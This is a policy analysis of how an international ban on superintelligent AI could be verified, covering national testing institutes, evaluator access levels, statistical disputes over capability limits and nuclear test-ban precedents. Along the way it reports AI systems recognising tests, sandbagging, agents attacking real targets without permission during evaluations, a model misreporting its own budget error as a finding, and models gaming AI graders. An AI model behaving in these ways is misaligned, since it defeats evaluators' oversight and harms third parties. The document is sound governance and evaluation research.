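The conditional treaty would expose states to more foreign scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues accept that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to recognise its results. They do not specify how much of a test report those institutes would see. But the treaty provides for chip tracking and for routine or challenge inspections, possibly by an international institution, so foreign officials could enter computing sites even if they never had access to a model.

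### Catching a false certificate

A national regulator might approve a dangerous model by mistake or because its government told it to. Aviation audits are better suited to finding mistakes than deliberate violations. A government gains little from letting its own airlines become unsafe, and a crash can expose poor oversight. But a government might want a forbidden AI capability, and a model that its developer never releases may cause no visible accident. Money-laundering controls are a closer comparison, since a country can profit from lax banks. However, the FATF can still be useful if it discovers a failure after the money has moved, while a ban on superintelligence has to prevent the first violation.

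Trager and colleagues offer several partial checks. The IAIO could keep a register of AI chips, which would make a large training run harder to hide. States could also assess one another independently, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. Outsiders could test a released model as ordinary customers and compare their results with the regulator's, but they could not test an unreleased model this way.

Trager and colleagues also recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections. A notice saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible than one from an outside inspector. They use the comparison to recommend the IAIO's monitoring service to smaller states. It applies more strongly to the United States and China, which would be inspecting their own companies.

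The conditional treaty would be better at finding undeclared training runs, because it includes inspections. It would do less about a declared model that the home institute had tested badly. To prove the testing was bad, a foreign institute would have to repeat it, which requires the access that national testing was meant to avoid. Technology might eventually help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this treaty among the proposals that rely on tools not yet good enough for the purpose, such as cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

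Belfield proposes a compromise in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An international agency would begin by harmonising national rules, and states might later let its auditors run tests inside their data centres. Those tests would make false certificates easier to catch, but states would give up the secrecy that made certification acceptable.

### Military models and a ban on superintelligence

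The certification scheme could not enforce a ban on superintelligence by itself. A government could build a superintelligent system in a defence laboratory, where the IAIO would have no authority, and keep its certificate. It could also move a licensed civilian model into a classified programme for further training. This military exemption, which resembles one in the EU's AI Act, depends on who builds a system and for what purpose, regardless of how capable it is. A chip register might show that thousands of chips had gone to the armed forces, but no rule would forbid it.

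This also matters for the civilian rules, because a government that suspected a rival's military of building superintelligence would have less reason to hold back its own companies.

Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would "ideally" cover military models, but they give no procedure for testing classified ones. Leaving tests to national institutes might make this more acceptable, because an army that would refuse foreign testers could admit security-cleared ones from its own country. Other states would then have only that government's word that the model had passed, and they would probably want stronger evidence for a ban on superintelligence.

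### Proposals in 2026

In September 2026, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an appeal led by Finland and Norway. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By October, Komaitis (2026) put the number of countries at more than 30 in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. The backers want mandatory testing before release and propose exploring a new institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This threshold resembles the conditional treaty's trigger, but crossing it would lead to a meeting and not necessarily to a pause.

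Komaitis supports the testing but would rather connect national institutes than create a central authority. Each institute would have to be accredited as skilled and secure enough to handle frontier models, and all would use common standards so that a test in London was comparable with one in Nairobi. He cites computer security response teams, which multiplied after a worm disrupted the internet in 1988 and later formed an international forum to share information. Accreditation would make careless certificates less likely. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent, because the security teams mostly wanted to stop the same attacks, while rival states may want to hide their models from each other.

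Some of the institutions needed for accreditation already exist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that the international networks through which countries recognise one another's accredited testing and certification in other industries be extended to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes membership of those networks in its criteria for assessing countries, along with joint investigations and rulings on foreign AI providers. These criteria record whether arrangements exist, which is easier to establish than whether they work.

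Certification also requires a national regulator. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described the American one as still at the design stage. The industry and the administration were moving towards a model based on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. If the United States adopted that model, the IAIO would have to judge whether a regulator close to the industry was independent enough to certify.

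## Model testing by governments today: what access testers get

The national institutes that the conditional treaty relies on already exist, and some of them test AI models before public release. Developers mostly give them access voluntarily. Developers have so far dealt with their own government or a friendly one, so the results are better evidence of what testers can learn than of what a rival state would allow.

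### The institutes and their network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes the executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence".

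In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about whether it could, so developers often give them versions with the safeguards weakened or removed.

The two institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They also belong to an international network that the American institute founded in November 2024. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the network's ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

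The network works on the science of testing. A joint exercise in July 2025 dealt with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and covered fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Members met again in Seoul in 2026 to continue agreeing on good practice. This should make tests in different countries easier to compare, but the network does not rule on whether a member's model is too capable.

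### What testers had, and what they found

Anthropic gave AISI and a private evaluator, Apollo Research, a week or less to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. AISI looked for signs that the model would act against its developers' intentions. Apollo found little deception, but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that complete transcripts of a developer's own tests can help outsiders check for this. They also find that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually catch only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

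Both governments have had deeper access when testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of the filters that screen requests and answers, along with the filters' scores, details of their design and a record of known weaknesses. The testers used these to look for ways around the filters. Developers benefit from this testing because they can fix whatever the testers find. They would have much less reason to help testers prove that a model had a prohibited capability.

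AISI's tests in 2026 focused on hacking. In spring it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model able to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. In simulations, the model attempted such attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

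Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's permission, including an attempted supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI has since strengthened the security of its test environment and acknowledges more work remains. An international inspectorate could have the same kind of accident with a model that a state had handed over reluctantly, and the state and the inspectors might blame each other.

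Inspectors would also have their own secrets to protect. In another AISI experiment, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the inspected state could read the model's records after a test, it might learn a good deal about the testers.

### Three levels of access

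Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports and found no common way to describe how much access evaluators received. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time, and includes everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: inputs, outputs and written reasoning, plus versions without safety training | Grey-box: the probabilities behind each output, and further training on the tester's own data | White-box: the model's internal activity, and full control over how further training changes it |
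| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, standing instructions, a list of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests, and how the model connects to tools | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Testers can switch off the filters and prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. They cannot be confident that an ability is absent, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The developer keeps its weights and design hidden, but a dishonest tester could use the version without filters to plan a real cyberattack.

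With AL2, testers can more reliably estimate the most a model can do. They can measure its performance with fewer samples by using the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and they can train it further on dangerous material, which can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Testers can also use the next-word probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer AL2 now without much risk.

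With AL3 access, testers can examine the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. White-box methods have exposed harmful behaviour in openly published models that black-box tests missed, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried AL3 access on a closed model. AL3 also carries the greatest risk of theft, because testers might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights, and the information about training data would help a competitor.

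A black-box test could therefore show that a model exceeded a capability limit, but it would give much weaker evidence that a model was below one. A state whose model complied would have to allow AL2 or AL3 access to convince a suspicious rival, so it might have to reveal more than a state whose model exceeded the limit.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of the risk with existing safeguards. Testers could work at the developer's offices, or use an interface that offers some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts would expire automatically and give them access only to what their role required, and the developer would log the files they opened. Non-disclosure agreements, background checks, escorts and supervised reading rooms would protect documents, and the developer could black out details that did not affect the results.

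Some of these measures would work between states. MIRI's draft treaty includes supervised and logged access to training data. Others depend on a shared legal system. A company can sue an evaluator who breaks a non-disclosure agreement, but it could do little about an inspector who had returned to a rival country. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An inspectorate that tested both American and Chinese models would have the same problem, with military consequences.

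### The EU's code and its legal power

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They read AL1 as the minimum, partly because signatories must already give evaluators the least restricted versions of a model for monitoring after its release, but they acknowledge that other readings are possible.

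The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, at least four times as long as the outside testers had with Sonnet 4.5. Its definition of best practice gives testers weaker protection because it is based on what developers generally accept. If all developers remained cautious about access, the minimum could stay low.

The code covers evaluators whom the developer has brought in. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office can do so if a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights by name. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer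 that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

This comes close to compulsory foreign testing, because many of the developers it covers are American. It also provides an independent court to hear disputes, which both versions of MIRI's draft lack. But the EU's authority depends on access to its market, so a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. The Act also excludes models used only for military purposes.

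### American testing and the bills before Congress

CAISI has no such power and works through voluntary agreements, though it is less clear how voluntary they are in practice. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the government was close to completing a voluntary system of review before release, amid doubts about whether companies could really decline. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that the administration effectively required approval before release, though not by law.

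The White House has also turned to private auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

According to Hashim and colleagues, three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government legal power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

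The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or began using them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations, and that the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

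Two of the draft's provisions would matter for a ban on superintelligence. Testing before internal use would cover models that a company never intended to sell. The draft would also let the American institute require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the institute could use this power to prohibit fully automated AI research. A limit on growth is closer to a capability limit than anything in the EU's code, although it would restrict the rate of improvement without setting a fixed ceiling.

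The draft has only one Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. It would also give the United States full control of inspection, so China would still have to trust the results the evaluators reported.

### Chinese models with public weights

American testers have examined several Chinese models without needing anyone's permission, because the developers published the weights. A tester who downloads the weights has white-box access to the model and can run it on their own computers for as long as they like, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer doesn't see the test questions.

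CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in this way. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American ones. AISI, which measured only hacking ability, put DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

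*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what testers lose without a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, so they had at most a week after the release to test the model.

The testers used two main tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of the target. The strongest American models gained full control on an average of 20 tasks. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

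Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had managed six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. That estimate is precise enough for a warning about a new model, but a state accused of breaking a treaty would have good grounds to contest it.

The way Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. If the model ran on Moonshot's servers, any private test questions would have passed through them, which would be a good reason to hold some back. AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as the other Chinese models once it had the weights, which Moonshot later released, according to TechInformed's *Open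 Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

Testing a model whose weights are public is a poor substitute for inspection under a ban, because testers get full access only when everyone else does. If they then find a prohibited capability, nobody can recall the copies.

China would have little reason to accept the findings either. CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes a mandate to assess "adversary" systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them and track international competition. The agency must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A rival could reasonably object to an agency with those duties acting as a judge, even if its measurements were accurate.

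### Foreign testers and military models

Developers have given early access only to foreign governments that are close allies of the developers' own countries. The British institute has tested American companies' models, and it has agreements or partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United States. American testers have gained access to Chinese models through public releases.

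The think tank IFP recommends that Congress give the American institute at least $84 million a year and that countries with national institutes build up their technical capacity for verification together. It also proposes that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. Joint guidelines would be a modest start, since neither country would have to give the other access to its models.

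All the models in these evaluations were commercial. CAISI, whose mandate also concerns commercial systems, leads unclassified evaluations and works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on testing methods. Its agreements of May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators from across the American government may take part, but the announcement does not mention foreign evaluators. This arrangement lets security officials examine companies' models, whereas a treaty covering military AI would require them to let foreigners examine the government's own.

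## Measuring a capability limit: why competent testers can disagree

Two governments could test the same model honestly and still disagree about whether it exceeds a capability limit, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once disagreed about the size of nuclear tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so testers may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even if engineers find ways to confirm a model's identity and protect both sides' secrets.

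### What a treaty would have to fix

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can do the work of an AI researcher. Before a score could count as a violation, the negotiators would have to agree on:

- the tasks, and who decides whether an answer is right
- the elicitation that testers may use
- the computing budget for each task, including how many attempts the model gets
- the pass mark, meaning the highest score that a permitted model may reach
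- the tolerated error, meaning how often the parties will accept a wrong verdict, and in which direction

If the treaty left any of these open, as MIRI's draft does, a state could contest a result without questioning anyone's honesty.

### A score of 46 against a limit of 50

Suppose the pass mark is 50%, and a model solves 46 out of 100 tasks. It appears to comply. But the tasks are only a sample of the work that the treaty is concerned with, and a different 100 would probably have given a different score. If p is the share of all such tasks that the model would solve, and n is the number of tasks in the test, the usual 95% margin of error is

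1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 46 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the interval runs from about 36% to 56%. The model could be well below the limit or clearly above it. A model exactly at the limit would score 46 or less about a quarter of the time.

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Testers would need about 600 tasks to reduce it to four points, and about 2,400 to reduce it to two. A model that can really do 55% of the tasks would score 50% or less in about 18% of tests with 100 tasks, but in fewer than 1% of tests with 600.

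This calculation assumes the tasks are independent. Test designers often write several tasks around the same program or dataset, and a model that fails one will probably fail the others. Suppose the 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group. They then provide as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45, independent tasks, and the margin grows to more than 14 points.

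Repeating the same tasks averages out luck within each run, but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expanded its main test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs (METR 2026). The additional tasks also narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models.

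### Tools, attempts and computing budgets

Adding tasks would not settle a disagreement about elicitation. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, recorded a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure. MindStudio, a software company, suggests that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as it might in an ordinary product.

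If a treaty set the limit at 80%, this model would comply under one setup and exceed the limit under the other, and neither tester would have made a mistake. The higher score seems more relevant, because an owner who wanted to use a forbidden ability would choose the better tools. But somebody may soon write even better tools, so a finding of compliance would have to expire or apply only to the methods testers knew about at the time.

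The computing budget similarly affects test results. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at the setting below.

Strict limits on attempts and tools might hide a change in the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The exception was a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and may have missed an acceleration.

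A tester can also set a budget too low by accident. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. It allowed those models too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Human inspectors could make the same mistake. A model that could solve 59 out of 100 tasks with enough computing time would solve about 46 on average if 22% of its runs ended early at random. If the limit were 50, the inspectors would wrongly record the model as below it.

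### Epoch AI's results for Fable 5.2 and Astra

The choice of tasks can change which of two models looks more capable. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one scale. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when Epoch AI gave the two models tasks from its own work. A treaty that limited scores on the index would treat the two models alike, while a limit of 75% on the work tasks would forbid Fable and permit Astra.

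Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks in October. Fable therefore gained 17 points and Astra none, although both new models were at the top of the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap is uncertain because the October test had only 11 tasks. With so few, one or two unusual tasks can make a large difference.

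Another test of professional work puts the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, chip design and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, even though Kan and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz describes its lead over Fable 5.2 as substantial. Lee had already found a similar split in the earlier models, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

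A percentage also means different things on different tests. On Epoch AI's work tasks, graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements, and the score is the share it meets. Only a score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65% averages. On a test with right and wrong answers, a model that scores 65% has completed 65 of 100 tasks, but on Epoch AI's tasks it may have completed none. Its score could rise from 65% to 95% with little practical effect, and the last five points might then let it replace a person.

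Even a limit on a single index could be disputed. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an index score of 164, and Mantell and Stewart give it 166, presumably because Epoch AI had re-estimated the scale with new results. If a treaty had set its limit at 165, Fable 5.1 would have been legal by one estimate and illegal by the other without any change to the model. The parties could avoid this by freezing a version of the index, but a frozen index would gradually become a poor guide to new models.

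Some tests are also faulty. When Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026, it verified one, found flaws in three, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. A state accused based on a flawed test would have a legitimate complaint.

### METR's longer and less checkable tasks

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

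Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. A successful ban should slow this growth, but inspectors would still have to start with tasks hard enough for the strongest existing models.

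Such tasks take a long time to prepare. If the inspectorate timed two experts on each of 600 tasks, and each expert took 32 hours per task, this would take 38,400 hours, or about 20 years for one person. Governments could easily afford that. It would be harder to replace the tasks whenever they leaked or became too easy, because the inspectorate would need a steady supply of people with the right skills.

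Scoring is a more serious problem. AI research involves judgement as well as code, and no program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Under a treaty that used only checkable tasks, inspectors might therefore overestimate how close a model was to replacing researchers, but scores on open-ended tasks would depend on the graders' opinions.

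AI graders would be quicker than human ones, but the inspected state or its rival might not trust them. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, and Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. Human graders would at least need to mark the answers without knowing which country's model had written them.

More access does not guarantee agreement either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers examine confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own work. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant, even though they had no treaty to enforce and little reason to deceive each other.

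### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that fails a forbidden task might have succeeded with a better method or another attempt. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But if the rate is 1%, another 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which the owner can find if there is an automatic way to check which attempts worked.

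This matters most for work such as searching for a mathematical proof or a flaw in a program, where failed attempts do little harm and one success is enough, and less for tasks that have to go right the first time. A treaty might therefore need to set a much lower pass mark for some abilities than for others, and to enforce it with tests that include many more attempts.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a long series of failures may not show what a model would do in use.

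### Several models working together

Testing each model separately may miss what several models could do together. Harack and colleagues include these combinations, or "aggregate models," among the open-ended challenges of evaluation. Combining models can have a large effect even when they do not cooperate in any sophisticated way.

Suppose two models each solve 46% of the tasks, and their successes are independent. If the owner gives every task to both and keeps any correct answer, the pair will solve 1 − 0.54², or about 71%. Each model alone would be under a 50% limit, but the pair would be far above it. In practice, models often fail on the same tasks, which reduces the gain, to zero if they solve exactly the same ones.

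The owner also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a program can check it but harder for open-ended work, where models have been poor judges. Owners could instead divide the work, for example by giving the mathematics to GPT-6 Astra and the programming to Fable 5.1.

Inspectors could not test every combination. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the models in each can be connected in different ways. A treaty could require tests only of the combinations that developers actually run, or of a few that experts consider especially powerful. It would also have to assign responsibility for cases where two countries' models each complied separately and a third country combined them.

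### False accusations and missed violations

A false accusation could force a company to give up a model that complied with the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, a finding against a state could also lead to sanctions or the use of force. Repeated false alarms would make governments less willing to believe a correct accusation, and might cause some to leave the treaty.

A missed violation could leave a state with a superintelligent system or the means to build one. Supporters of a ban regard this as a threat to human survival, and it would be hard to reverse once the weights had been copied. This gives them a strong argument for accepting more false alarms than a criminal court would. But attacking a nuclear-armed state because of a mistaken test could also be catastrophic, so the treaty's drafters cannot treat false alarms as harmless.

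If F is the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from a missed violation, inspectors should act when the probability of a violation exceeds F/(F + M). If a missed violation is nine times as harmful, they should act above 10%. The threshold also depends on the action. A short pause for more tests does far less harm than an air strike, so a treaty could require a pause at 10% and near certainty before anyone used force.

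The rules on proof determine which mistake is more common. The table assumes a limit of 50% and allows a wrong verdict at most 5% of the time for a model exactly at the limit.

| | 100 tasks | 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score that proves a violation | 59% | 53.5% |
| Chance of proving it when the true rate is 55% | 24% | 78% |
| Highest score that proves compliance | 41% | 46.5% |
| Chance of proving it when the true rate is 45% | 24% | 78% |

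With 100 tasks, any score from 42 to 58 proves neither compliance nor violation. Three-quarters of models with a true success rate of 55% won't be found in violation if the accuser has the burden of proof, and three-quarters of those with a true rate of 45% won't be found compliant if the developer has it.

The number of false accusations also depends on how many models are near the limit. Suppose inspectors give 600 tasks to each of 100 models, of which five have a true rate of 55% and the rest are exactly at the limit. They would correctly accuse about four and wrongly accuse four or five. If the 95 compliant models had a true rate of 45% instead, inspectors would wrongly accuse almost none of them. Negotiators could therefore prevent many disputes by setting the limit well above the rates of the models they intended to permit, if it were still low enough to be safe.

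### Repeat tests by a second team

A second team could repeat a disputed test. If it used the same tasks and setup, it might find a mistake, such as a budget that was too small. New tasks would also add information, since two sets of 100 tasks have a combined margin of error of about seven points.

If two teams each used a different set of 100 tasks, their scores would differ by at least 10 points about one time in six by chance alone. Each government would prefer the score that suited it, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to combine the results.

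Although a capability limit concerns a model's best performance, counting the highest score that any team achieved would be unfair to the developer. If a model's true success rate were 45% and five teams each tested it on a different set of 100 tasks, there would be about an even chance that at least one score exceeded 50%. It would be better to let the teams compete to find the best prompts and tools, then test the winning method once on new tasks and count only that result.

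The inspected state might ask to see the tasks, but a developer who knew them could prepare the model for them. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep the detailed content of some evaluations secret. They also expect an inspected state to demand proof that a hidden test has no other purpose, such as gathering intelligence. They suggest developing some fully public tests that both sides can use to check the hidden ones. If a model did much better on one set than on the other, the teams would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

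### A joint technical panel

A panel could include experts chosen by the inspected state, by the state that accused it and by countries acceptable to both. Majority voting would prevent either side from blocking a decision, though both would have to accept that they might lose. The panel could decide whether testers had followed the agreed setup, whether a task was faulty and whether the graders had scored the results reasonably. It should not have to decide which abilities are dangerous, because the treaty should have settled that.

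Given a score of 46 out of 100, an honest panel could only order more tests. The treaty would need to specify whether the model could keep running in the meantime and what happens if the evidence remains inconclusive. Without these rules, a state could delay a decision for months by raising one technical objection after another.

The panel would also need to see evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on what Anthropic had removed. A treaty panel could report on similar terms. Other governments would then know whether they were taking much on trust, but they still could not check the reasoning themselves.

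### A burden of proof on the developer

The developer knows the most about the model, including how it performed in earlier tests, so a treaty could require the developer to prove compliance. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 was a voluntary step in this direction. OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A rival state would want evidence for such answers, because it could not assume that a developer under government orders was telling the truth.

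This rule would make the limit stricter in practice. To have a 95% chance of clearing its model, a developer would have to keep the model's true success rate to about 34% on a test with 100 tasks, or 43% on one with 600. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests. They would also have a reason to reveal more about their models, since an accuser can always attribute a low score to weak elicitation.

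## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a dispute over a measured limit

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also give them an opportunity to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

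The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never reached agreement. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. The nuclear powers kept testing intensively underground, as a participant in later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007).

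### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests rather than ban them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests above 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until 1990, but both sides said they would observe the limit from 1976. As with a limit on AI capabilities, checking compliance depended on measurements that each side had to make itself or trust its rival to make.

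The negotiators knew that new devices often explode with slightly more or less force than their designers predict, so they allowed for unintended breaches. MIRI's draft AI treaty is harsher, since it treats any unauthorised training run above its limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

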